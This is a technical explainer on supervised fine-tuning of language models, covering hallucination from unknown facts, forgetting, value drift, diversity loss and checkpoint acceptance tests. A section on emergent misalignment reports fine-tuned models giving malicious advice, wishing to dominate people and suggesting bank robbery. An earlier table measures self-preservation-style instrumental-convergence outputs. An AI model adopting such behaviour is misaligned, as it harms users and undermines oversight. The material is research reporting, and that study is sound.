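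Suppose a labeller writes a correct biography of someone the model has no information about. SFT trains the model to give those words a higher probability, which it can do by memorising the biography or by learning to supply specific names and dates whenever a question calls for them. That habit carries over to questions about other people the model has no information about, where the details will be false. The same demonstration would be harmless for a model that knew the facts, so labellers cannot judge a demonstration by its accuracy alone.

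#### How Gekhman and colleagues sorted the facts

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of such demonstrations on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. The study used short questions built from the Wikidata database, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

First they estimated which answers the base model already knew. They asked each question with ten prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt they took one greedy answer, generated by choosing the most probable token at each step, and 16 random samples at temperature 0.5. This gave 170 answers per question, which they used to define four categories.

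| Category | Greedy answers | Random samples | Share of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always correct | Not used | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes correct | Not used | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never correct | Sometimes correct | 17% |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | 36% |

A later check supported the Unknown category, since models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly even after fine-tuning. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) uses a similar method with three categories to identify which facts are new to a model.

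#### Slow learning and lost accuracy

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown examples. They compared early stopping, at the epoch with the best accuracy on a separate set of questions, with training for 50 epochs. The early stopping point was usually between the fifth and tenth epochs. By the end of the 50 epochs, the model had fitted every training example.

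The model fitted Unknown examples much more slowly than known ones. At the early stopping point, it correctly answered most of the known training examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference to test accuracy at that point. After 50 epochs, the Unknown examples clearly reduced test accuracy, and the reduction grew with their share of the data.

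The table gives accuracy for models trained on examples from a single category, and for one trained on the natural mixture. None of the test questions appeared in training.

| Training examples | All test questions: early stopping / 50 epochs | HighlyKnown test questions: early stopping / 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% / 40.0% | 98.7% / 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% / 43.2% | 98.4% / 97.5% |
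| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% / 35.4% | 95.0% / 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% / 25.8% | 95.6% / 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% / 41.8% | 98.0% / 95.5% |

The model trained for 50 epochs on Unknown facts could no longer answer almost half of the questions that the base model had always answered correctly. Training on the natural mixture did much less damage, so the worst figures apply to an extreme dataset.

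Across the mixed datasets, a simple linear formula described the effect:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

$N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and Unknown training examples that the model has fitted, and $|D|$ is the size of the dataset. If half of the dataset is Unknown and the model fits all of it, the last term lowers accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. The formula explained 86% of the variance. Fitting Unknown examples also lowered accuracy on kinds of question absent from training, but by less.

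The table is also evidence against the view that SFT teaches only style. Every dataset had the same question-and-answer format, yet training on MaybeKnown facts gave better results than training on HighlyKnown ones. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the choice of examples affects how well a model uses what it already knows.

Early stopping worked well here because all the questions were of one type. The researchers warn that it may work less well with a mixture of tasks, each with its own best stopping point. They also tested only one model, with answers of a few words. Their stopping rule used accuracy on questions, which is a different test from stopping at the lowest validation loss.

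### What the model learns to do when it does not know

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), by Katie Kang and colleagues, examined how a model responds after SFT to questions it cannot answer. According to the summary in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), the model imitates the responses paired with unknown examples in its training data. It should therefore tend to invent facts if those responses state facts confidently, and to refuse if they are refusals.

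Gekhman and colleagues tried the second kind of training by replacing the answers to all Unknown examples, which made up half of the dataset, with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of test questions and was right on 61.8% of those. Correct answers therefore fell from 43.0% of all questions to about 36%, but wrong answers fell much further, from 57.0% to about 22%. After 50 epochs, accuracy on the questions the model answered was still 61.8%.

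#### Separating known and unknown claims

Real demonstrations often mix known and unknown facts in one response, so *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) sorted individual factual claims. For each one, another language model wrote five questions, and the base model answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got an answer supporting it and no more than two got an answer contradicting it. The other model then rewrote the demonstration without the unknown claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little remained.

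This method, Recall Rewrite, was applied to 3,468 demonstrations from OpenAssistant, a public collection written by volunteers. The base model, the small Qwen3-4B, had already learned 79.4% of the factual claims, so about a fifth of the facts in this ordinary set of demonstrations were new to it.

They then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. After ordinary SFT, the model refused four requests, and the evidence supported 36.0% of the claims in its other responses. After Recall Rewrite, it refused 252 requests, and the supported share rose to 56.2%. These figures imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000. Supported claims also fell, from 5,061 to 2,561, so the model became more accurate partly by making far fewer claims.

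A further experiment, by Becker and colleagues, gives stronger evidence for Schulman's argument. They made three training sets with the same prompts, the same 302 refusals and 1,777 other responses. The sets differed only in the share of factual claims in those other responses that were known.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals in 500 biography requests | Supported claims in the other responses |
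|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The model learned to decline from the refusals only when its other demonstrations stayed within its knowledge. A plausible explanation is that the fully known set follows a consistent rule of answering when the model knows the facts and refusing when it doesn't. The other sets also contain confident answers that rely on facts the model doesn't know, so it cannot learn that rule from them. The sets with 50% and 0% known claims performed almost identically, so the results don't show the steady decline that Gekhman and colleagues found. The sets also differed in the number of claims per response, and the experiment covered only one base model.

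Training a model to refuse unanswerable questions can also increase its unjustified refusals. On questions about invented concepts, Recall Rewrite raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused from 43.9% to 66.3%, but the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 79.0% to 71.4%. The trained model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, most of them requests for creative writing.

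These habits affect which responses reinforcement learning can reinforce. If a policy refuses 0.8% of the time, as the ordinary model did on biographies, a group of eight responses has only about a 6% chance of containing a refusal. DPO can use refusals that another model wrote, so it depends less on the policy's own samples. In Becker and colleagues' tests of the published Olmo 3 7B checkpoints, refusals rose from nine after SFT to 200 after DPO, and the supported share of claims rose from 30.7% to 45.7%.

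### Interference with facts the model already had

Schulman's argument is about a habit of answering without knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues, who include the lead researcher of the 2024 experiments, tested another explanation for the errors on known facts. In their account, new facts partly overwrite old ones that the model stores in a similar way.

They repeated the main result with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on known questions left out of training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. When the training data contained no unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

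Next they taught the model invented places and the countries they belonged to. Some had names that resembled real places, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the harm came only from learning to answer without knowledge, both kinds should have caused it. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the codes lowered it by no more than 4 points.

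The effect also increased with the similarity between the model's internal representations of the new names and those of real cities. The researchers measured this similarity before fine-tuning the model on 10,000 places of each kind.

| New names | Average similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on known places |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
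| Realistic names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. Let $k_x$ be the internal representation of a place $x$, and $u_y$ the direction in the model's output that raises the score of answer $y$. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the score of answer $y$ for Milan by

$$\Delta s_y(\text{Milan})=\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_{\text{Greece}}-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\;k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

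$\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar u$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets are dot products. The last factor is large when the two names have similar representations, so the update also moves the model's answer for Milan towards "Greece". After enough such updates, "Greece" can score higher than "Italy". The formula predicts which kinds of name cause more forgetting, but not how much they cause.

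Measurements inside the model fit this account. In the first epoch, the representations of known places moved by about 5% on the researchers' scale with both realistic names and codes. The movement then stopped with codes but continued to about 11% with realistic names.

The effect of SFT also depends on which layers it trains. Training only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, produced a model that correctly answered 94.6% of the known training questions but only 1.0% of the unknown ones. It also correctly answered 93.1% of the known questions left out of training, so in this experiment the model could learn the task without storing the new facts. Training only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, gave almost the same results as training the whole model.

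These results change the explanation of Gekhman and colleagues' findings more than they refute Schulman's claim. Kaplan and colleagues measured errors on questions the model could once answer, whereas Schulman is mainly concerned with questions it never could answer. The random codes also look unlike real names, so the model could learn to answer confidently about codes without doing the same for people or places. Becker and colleagues' results on refusals are better evidence about the habit of answering confidently. SFT probably causes both kinds of problem, errors on questions the model could once answer and confident answers to questions it never could.

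The damage was smaller with Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 Alpaca examples, accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below the base model's.

### Adding facts by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can add facts, even though it does so slowly. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, the model learned all of the invented places, even when there were a million. Kaplan and colleagues also reduced the forgetting of old facts by keeping a frozen copy of the model from early in training and adding a penalty when the new output probabilities moved away from the copy's. This is similar to the KL penalty in RLHF, but it applies to the training examples rather than the policy's own responses. Accuracy on known facts then fell by about 2 points instead of 15, while the model learned almost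 as many new facts.

However, the researchers tested the model on the same questions they had trained it on. A high score shows that the model stored an answer to each question, but the definition of knowledge acquisition also requires it to answer reworded questions and use the facts elsewhere.

In a 2023 comparison of fine-tuning and retrieval, Ovadia and colleagues found that models learned new facts better when the training text stated each fact in many ways. Retrieval, which puts relevant documents in the prompt, still worked better overall. Becker and colleagues likewise recommend retrieval or further pretraining for adding knowledge, because a model needs a lot of evidence to learn a fact reliably and the SFT stage is small. Paraphrases must also be accurate, and they add training on facts that may interfere with old ones.

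Raghavendra and colleagues tested whether a model can use what it has learned. They collected 100 news events that happened after Llama 3 8B's training data ended and wrote two questions about each. For example, the first question in one pair was which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the second was who that artist's father was. To answer the second question, the model must combine the new event with an older fact. They report that models first trained to reason in several steps learned and used the new events better than the base model did.

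Before any training on the events, the base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly, and the model trained on multi-step reasoning answered 32%. On the two-step questions, the scores were 12% and 27%. The reasoning training contained no information about the events, so the improvement must have come from better use of old knowledge or better guesses. To show that SFT has added facts, a team should therefore compare the checkpoint with both the base model and a checkpoint that had the same kind of training without those facts.

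### One biography through four checks

In an invented example, a demonstration describes Edda Carrowmore, a botanist who was born in Perth, Scotland, in 1871 and catalogued the mosses of Skye. The base model gets her biography right in 0 of 16 samples. If the samples are independent, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 17%, so the team should try more prompts before treating the facts as unknown.

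Suppose the response has 60 tokens, eight of which carry the facts. Before training, the loss is 0.5 nats on an ordinary token and 6 on a factual one, for an average of 1.23. After one epoch, these losses fall to 0.2 and 5, and the average to 0.84. The training loss has dropped by almost a third, but each factual token still has a probability of less than 1%. After many epochs, the losses might be 0.05 and 0.1, and the average about 0.06. The model then has about a 45% chance of reproducing all eight factual tokens, given the demonstrated text around them.

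| Check | After one epoch | Text memorised | Facts learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Format of the response | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| "Which river runs through Edda Carrowmore's birthplace?" | Wrong or a guess | Wrong or a guess | The Tay |
| "Tell me about the architect Tobias Quellmark", also invented | May invent a life or decline | May invent a life or decline | May invent a life or decline |

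The training loss shows whether the model has memorised the demonstration, but only the question about the river tests whether it can use the facts. The format check gives the same result in all three cases, because even after one epoch the model can write a well-formed biography with the wrong town and date. A single correct answer could be luck, so the team would need several questions about Carrowmore and similar questions about many other people.

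Asking about Quellmark tests what the model learned to do when it has no facts. The result does not depend on whether the model learned Carrowmore's biography, and one demonstration would barely affect the result. The team should ask about many people like Quellmark and compare the checkpoint with one trained on the same prompts, but with the unknown claims removed from the demonstrations. If the ordinary checkpoint invents more biographies, the unknown facts in its demonstrations are the likely cause. In RLHF, a fluent invented biography could also earn a high reward unless labellers had looked up the people described when comparing such responses.

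## Behaviour that survives or is lost after the supervised stage

A habit a model acquires during SFT, such as inventing biographies, does less harm if later training removes it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined whether later training changes the opinions a model expresses. They fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca's synthetic tasks. They then applied PPO with a learned reward model, DPO, or SimPO, which is related to DPO but needs no reference model.

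At intervals during training, each model answered 550 questions five times each. The questions covered 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand, and agreement was 92%. Their main measure, drift magnitude, is the change in a stance's average probability between the start and end of a training stage.

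SFT on WildChat or Alpaca changed the models' stances quickly, although neither dataset was designed to teach opinions. On immigration, WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and most of the increase came in the first 9% of training steps. Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These changes match the data, since 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

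Preference training had less effect. The table gives the change in the probability of support after training on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, but that is too strong. The largest exceeds the 0.15 that Alpaca produced on immigration.

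Their explanation is that the preferred and rejected responses in common preference datasets usually take similar stances and differ mainly in style. To test this, they generated a supporting and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. When they labelled the supporting responses as preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, but PPO did not change it. When they reversed the labels, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition.

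They attribute PPO's result to the KL penalty, and a smaller penalty did allow larger changes. But the penalty may not be the whole explanation, because PPO had raised support for immigration by 0.11 on UltraFeedback, where the contrast in stance was weaker. The synthetic pairs also contained no neutral answers, so the reward model may have had little basis for scoring neutral answers.

Much larger models show a similar pattern. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal post from 2026, compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and SFT. The two versions of each model scored similarly on ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and cheating in a programming task. The team warns that this may not hold for other model families.

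Some of these traits could still originate in reinforcement learning, because a model can pick them up from the teacher model that wrote its SFT responses. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, the same Google DeepMind team trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. The resulting model often doubted that the year was 2026 when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but not when the team used the original Olmo responses.

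For 734 of the prompts, at least one of the two responses mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses to these prompts with Olmo's removed the confusion, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. A team that finds an unwanted behaviour in its checkpoint therefore can't count on removing it by filtering out the obvious examples.

### Changes across published checkpoints

Researchers can compare the published Olmo checkpoints to find the training stage in which a behaviour changes, but these comparisons don't show which part of the stage caused the change.

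Four papers track different behaviours. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) examines outputs consistent with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different goals would seek similar means, such as resources or protection from shutdown. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) measures harmful responses to roleplay prompts. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tests whether a model judges a source differently when the source's methods are incoherent or its statistics are fabricated. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) counts how often a model fails to recall information given earlier in the prompt.

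| Behaviour | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental-convergence outputs, Olmo 3 | 25% | 38% | 12% |
| Harmful roleplay responses, Olmo 3 | 39.3% | 70.0% | Not reported |
| Sensitivity to incoherent methods, Olmo 3 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity to fabricated statistics, Olmo 3 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Recall failures per 400 tests, OLMo 2 7B | 58 | 49 | 48 |

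Recall improved mostly during SFT, since the OLMo 2 base model had failed 194 times. The model was vulnerable to fabricated statistics after SFT and remained so through every later stage, even as it got better at noticing incoherent methods.

The share of instrumental-convergence outputs peaked at 46% during RLVR, then fell below the SFT level. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed the rise. The test had only 76 items. Of the 19 that produced such an output after SFT, six still did at the end, along with three others that had not done so after SFT.

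The roleplay result shows that preference training can make a fault worse. The size of the increase is probably not typical, because the researchers took the prompts from a group they had identified as vulnerable only after DPO.

#### Variety in responses

Later stages restored little of the diversity that SFT had removed. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table shows the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

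| Olmo 3 7B variant | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Think learned from the reasoning traces of only two teacher models. Instruct's further round of SFT used data from more sources and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity, much more than reinforcement learning recovered in Think. But more SFT can undo an improvement. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that the same round made Olmo's explanations of its own answers less useful for predicting its behaviour.

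Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses, 83% of the fall in variety remained on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, compared with 38% on MBPP, a programming test. RL-Zero, which skipped SFT and DPO, kept most of its variety but was much less reliable than Think. Its versions solved 49% to 61% of GSM8K problems with a single answer, while Think solved 93%.

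### Benchmark scores lost by InstructGPT

OpenAI used the term "alignment tax" for the abilities that GPT-3 lost as it became InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports reading scores for a model whose PPO training included pretraining text. The last column shows these scores beside those of the other 175-billion-parameter models. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of a reference answer.

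| Test | GPT-3 | SFT baseline | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

Mixing in pretraining text recovered 16.2 of the 20.6 points that the PPO model had lost on SQuADv2, but only 2.1 of 14.4 on DROP. Both scores returned to about the level of the SFT baseline. The mixture may repair damage from PPO but not from SFT, though the scores can't establish this because PPO did not start from that baseline.

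The mixture adds a term to the PPO objective $J(\pi)$:

$$J_{\text{mix}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+\gamma\,E_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a passage from the pretraining data and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the new term. The KL penalty applies only to the policy's responses to the PPO prompts, so an update can improve those responses while making the model worse at handling other text. The new term trains the policy to keep predicting that other text well. This may be why mixing in pretraining data helped when a much stronger KL penalty had not.

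*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a simplified theory of why old data helps in SFT. Suppose that a model shows an old behaviour with probability $b$ and a new one with probability $1-b$, and that the two do not overlap. If a share $\lambda$ of the training data shows the old behaviour, the part of the loss that depends on $b$ is

$$-\lambda\log b-(1-\lambda)\log(1-b)$$

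This is lowest when $b=\lambda$. The best solution therefore drops the old behaviour completely when there are no old examples, and keeps it 10% of the time when they make up 10% of the data. A real language model has more freedom, because it can use the prompt to tell when each behaviour is appropriate. The theory therefore explains why old data helps but doesn't determine how much a team needs.

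### Forgetting under SFT and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also preserve old abilities better than SFT. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. The GRPO runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, including general knowledge, instruction-following and programming.

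As GRPO improved the new skill, the old scores hardly changed. SFT reached similar accuracy on the new task only with substantial losses elsewhere, especially when the new task was mathematics. The best predictor of forgetting was

$$E_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\text{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\pi$ the model after it. This distance explained 71% of the variance in forgetting among the language models. It uses only prompts from the new task, so a team can calculate it without knowing which old abilities are at risk.

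The researchers think GRPO causes less forgetting than SFT because it trains the model on its own responses, which keeps the model close to solutions it was already likely to produce. SFT pulls the model towards the demonstrations, even when they are very different from its own responses.

One experiment used a small image classifier that had to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so many sets of labels were equally correct. SFT caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used an arbitrary correct set, but less when it used the correct set closest to the original model's predictions. The choice of demonstrations can therefore matter more than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning.

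Other researchers dispute parts of this account. Lai and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to training on wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues reply that a method without negative updates also stayed close to the original model when it learned from the model's own responses. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that SFT usually causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but in its simulations with simple probability distributions, SFT can cause less if the starting policy has a single peak.

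Reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve abilities either, and over long training even small updates can add up to a large change in the policy. InstructGPT's PPO model scored 14 points lower on SQuADv2 than the SFT baseline. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* reports that in an Olmo 3 model trained on code by GRPO without SFT, recall of information from the prompt fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps.

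A later stage can sometimes restore what SFT has damaged. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning recovered performance on unfamiliar problems that had declined during SFT, but not if SFT had gone on too long. This evidence, like that from *RL's Razor*, comes from training without a learned reward model.

### Whether the stages can be separated

Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, argue that each stage necessarily damages the result of the one before it. Their first theorem assumes that the supervised checkpoint matches the demonstrators' distribution exactly, and that reinforcement learning then finds the best policy under the KL-penalised objective. The SFT loss, averaged over the demonstrations, then rises by

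$$C(\beta)=E_x\left[\log Z(x)-\frac{1}{\beta}E_{y\sim\pi^{\text{SFT}}}[r(x,y)]\right]\ge0$$

Suppose demonstrators give two answers equally often, with rewards of 0 and 1, and $\beta=0.5$. The best policy gives the better answer 88% of the time. Its loss on the demonstrations rises from 0.69 to 1.13, although its average reward also rises, from 0.5 to 0.88.

The theorem is correct under its assumptions but implies little about quality. A model that matches the demonstrators exactly already has the lowest possible expected loss, so any change in its probabilities raises that loss. If some demonstrations are worse than others, reinforcement learning is meant to move the model away from the worse ones.

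According to the second theorem, SFT after reinforcement learning lowers the reward that reinforcement learning had reached. The theorem assumes that reinforcement learning ended at a maximum of the reward and that SFT then moves the policy away from it, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

Niu and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B to judge whether sentences are grammatical, using SFT and GRPO in both orders. When SFT came first, SFT loss rose sharply once GRPO began and eventually exceeded the base model's. When SFT came last, final accuracy was about 67%, compared with 69% for the base model. The rise in loss may partly reflect changes in wording, because GRPO rewarded the right label and not the demonstrator's exact response.

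These results come from one small model on one dataset. They show that an SFT result may not last through the next stage, but not that a team must optimise both stages together. Jiang and colleagues also call SFT and reinforcement learning interdependent, but they mean that each can reinforce the other.

### Emergent misalignment

SFT can also change behaviour in areas the demonstrations don't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with a response that contained a security vulnerability. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as malicious advice or a wish to dominate people, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o almost never did so.

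The researchers did not find the same broad misalignment when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the vulnerable code alone did not cause the change. The misaligned model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give a user unsafe code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect outside programming. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers. Only the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment, and they did so in all eight fields. A model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

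To explain the misalignment, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which they associate with a "toxic persona", was more active in the misaligned models. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity suppressed such answers. This is good evidence that the feature influences the behaviour, though not that it is the only cause.

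Reinforcement learning, like SFT, can make a model broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues found this when they rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for bad answers. They think training may easily produce a general misaligned character because the model already represents one.

Ordinary mistakes in demonstrations seem less dangerous than these synthetic datasets. With human-written data, Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The effect was also easy to reverse in their tests, where fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment measured after training on insecure code.

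Checks on the narrow task would not reveal the problem because they include no questions about money, health or politics. If the validation set contains more examples of insecure code, a low loss shows only that the model has learned to write it. A format check would pass because the code is complete and in the right place.

Changing how training loss falls may not help either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules but found no strong runs with better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. Misalignment also varied between questions, and the model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would be affected. A test with only a few general questions could therefore miss the misalignment.

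### Which faults later training can correct

RLHF can correct a fault if labellers see it in the comparisons and the reward model learns to penalise it. The KL penalty does little to prevent the correction, since the model can lose a common habit without diverging much from the supervised model. But if the preference data favours a fault, RLHF will make it more common.

If the comparisons never cover a behaviour, the reward model can't score it reliably. The best policy only reweights the checkpoint's probabilities by reward, so responses with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had after SFT. If every answer to a prompt gets the same reward, a malicious answer that the checkpoint gave 20% of the time remains just as common. Real training can still change such behaviour as a side effect, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. InstructGPT's reading scores,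 for example, fell although no one had rewarded worse reading. Verifiable rewards leave almost all behaviour outside the checked task unscored.

A fault that appears only under conditions the tests omit can pass through every stage without anyone noticing it.

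## Building an acceptance test for the supervised checkpoint

Correcting a fault usually takes less compute before the next stage begins than after. Hugging Face's first SFT runs for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, took 30 to 90 minutes on eight GPUs. Reinforcement learning for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 15 days, or six with faster software. The comparison is rough because the SFT runs used small trial datasets, but a team can often repeat SFT several times with the compute that one failed reinforcement learning run would use.

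### How published pipelines choose

For Tülu 3 in 2024, the Allen Institute for AI scored checkpoints on six categories of task and kept a second suite of tests unseen until the final evaluation, a pattern it followed for its later models. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the OLMo 2 team reused the unseen suite and every category except code. The team tried different SFT and DPO settings on earlier development checkpoints and found that OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than Tülu 3's recipe used for Llama 3.1, so good settings for one base model can be poor for another.

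For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues trained SFT candidates for two epochs at several learning rates and compared them on a suite of benchmarks. They then tried the best candidates on a set of informal questions they call "vibe tests". The final SFT checkpoint was a weighted average of two checkpoints trained at different learning rates.

After 1,000 steps of RLVR, the average over ten benchmarks was 71.9 when training started from the SFT checkpoint and 74.1 when it started from the DPO checkpoint. This single comparison between stages supports including DPO, but it can't show whether a different SFT candidate would have given a better final model.

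Hugging Face used a wider range of tests for SmolLM3, including benchmarks of single skills, long-document tasks, altered versions of known problems to detect overfitting, and conversations with intermediate checkpoints. The developers also repeated the base model's benchmarks to check whether post-training had lowered the scores. They had started training before many of the tests were ready, and later called this a mistake.

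They compared learning rates and numbers of epochs using scores measured right after SFT. Training for five epochs instead of one raised the average score by a few points but nearly doubled the reasoning mode's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Kang and colleagues' results on repeated examples suggest that such a gain may not last through reinforcement learning.

*Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) describes a pipeline that relied heavily on model averaging. Its developers trained a mathematics model for eight epochs, kept the seventh checkpoint, and averaged it with a more general SFT model. They later added checkpoints trained with GRPO to the average, partly because the SFT checkpoint was still slightly better at mathematics.

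In 2026, Stoianov and colleagues did the most extensive testing of finished models. They used 500 past conversations to compare checkpoints of their customer-support agent, then ran a nine-day trial with about 19,000 customers. The trial directly compared one agent trained by SFT with two trained by GRPO, but the team did not compare several supervised checkpoints as starting points for GRPO.

Kang and colleagues made that comparison in their mathematics experiments and found that the best checkpoint after SFT was often not the best one to train further. They note that companies often give SFT and reinforcement learning to separate teams with different measures of success. The two teams should agree on the acceptance test before SFT begins.

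### The tests in order of cost

The tests below start with those that take the fewest resources to run and whose failure can make later results meaningless. The sample sizes are reasonable starting points for a general assistant, but a team with a narrower product may need smaller ones.

| Test | Question | Comparison | Sample | Response to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline faults | Does the saved model work as it did in training? | The model before saving or merging | 20 examples checked token by token, and one benchmark | Repair the code, mask or template; retrain if the fault affected training |
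| Format | Can the next stage score the responses? | A fixed limit for each kind of prompt | 300 free samples of each kind | Repair the template or parser; add demonstrations of the failing kind |
| Quality | Which candidate responds best? | The other candidates, and the base model with a good prompt | 500 held-out prompts | Collect more or better demonstrations |
| Facts and abilities | What has the model lost? | The base model on the same questions | 1,000 questions | Use an earlier checkpoint; remove unknown claims; mix in pretraining text |
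| Unrelated prompts | Has behaviour changed elsewhere? | The base model and the last accepted checkpoint | At least 300 different prompts | Find the data source responsible and replace its responses |
| Spread and coverage | Are some responses much better than the usual ones? | The other candidates and the base model | 16 responses to each of 300 prompts | Use an earlier checkpoint, more varied demonstrations or easier training prompts |
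| Pilot | Does the next stage improve the model? | The best two candidates | At least two short runs of each | Check the reward and settings, then try another checkpoint |

#### Pipeline faults and format

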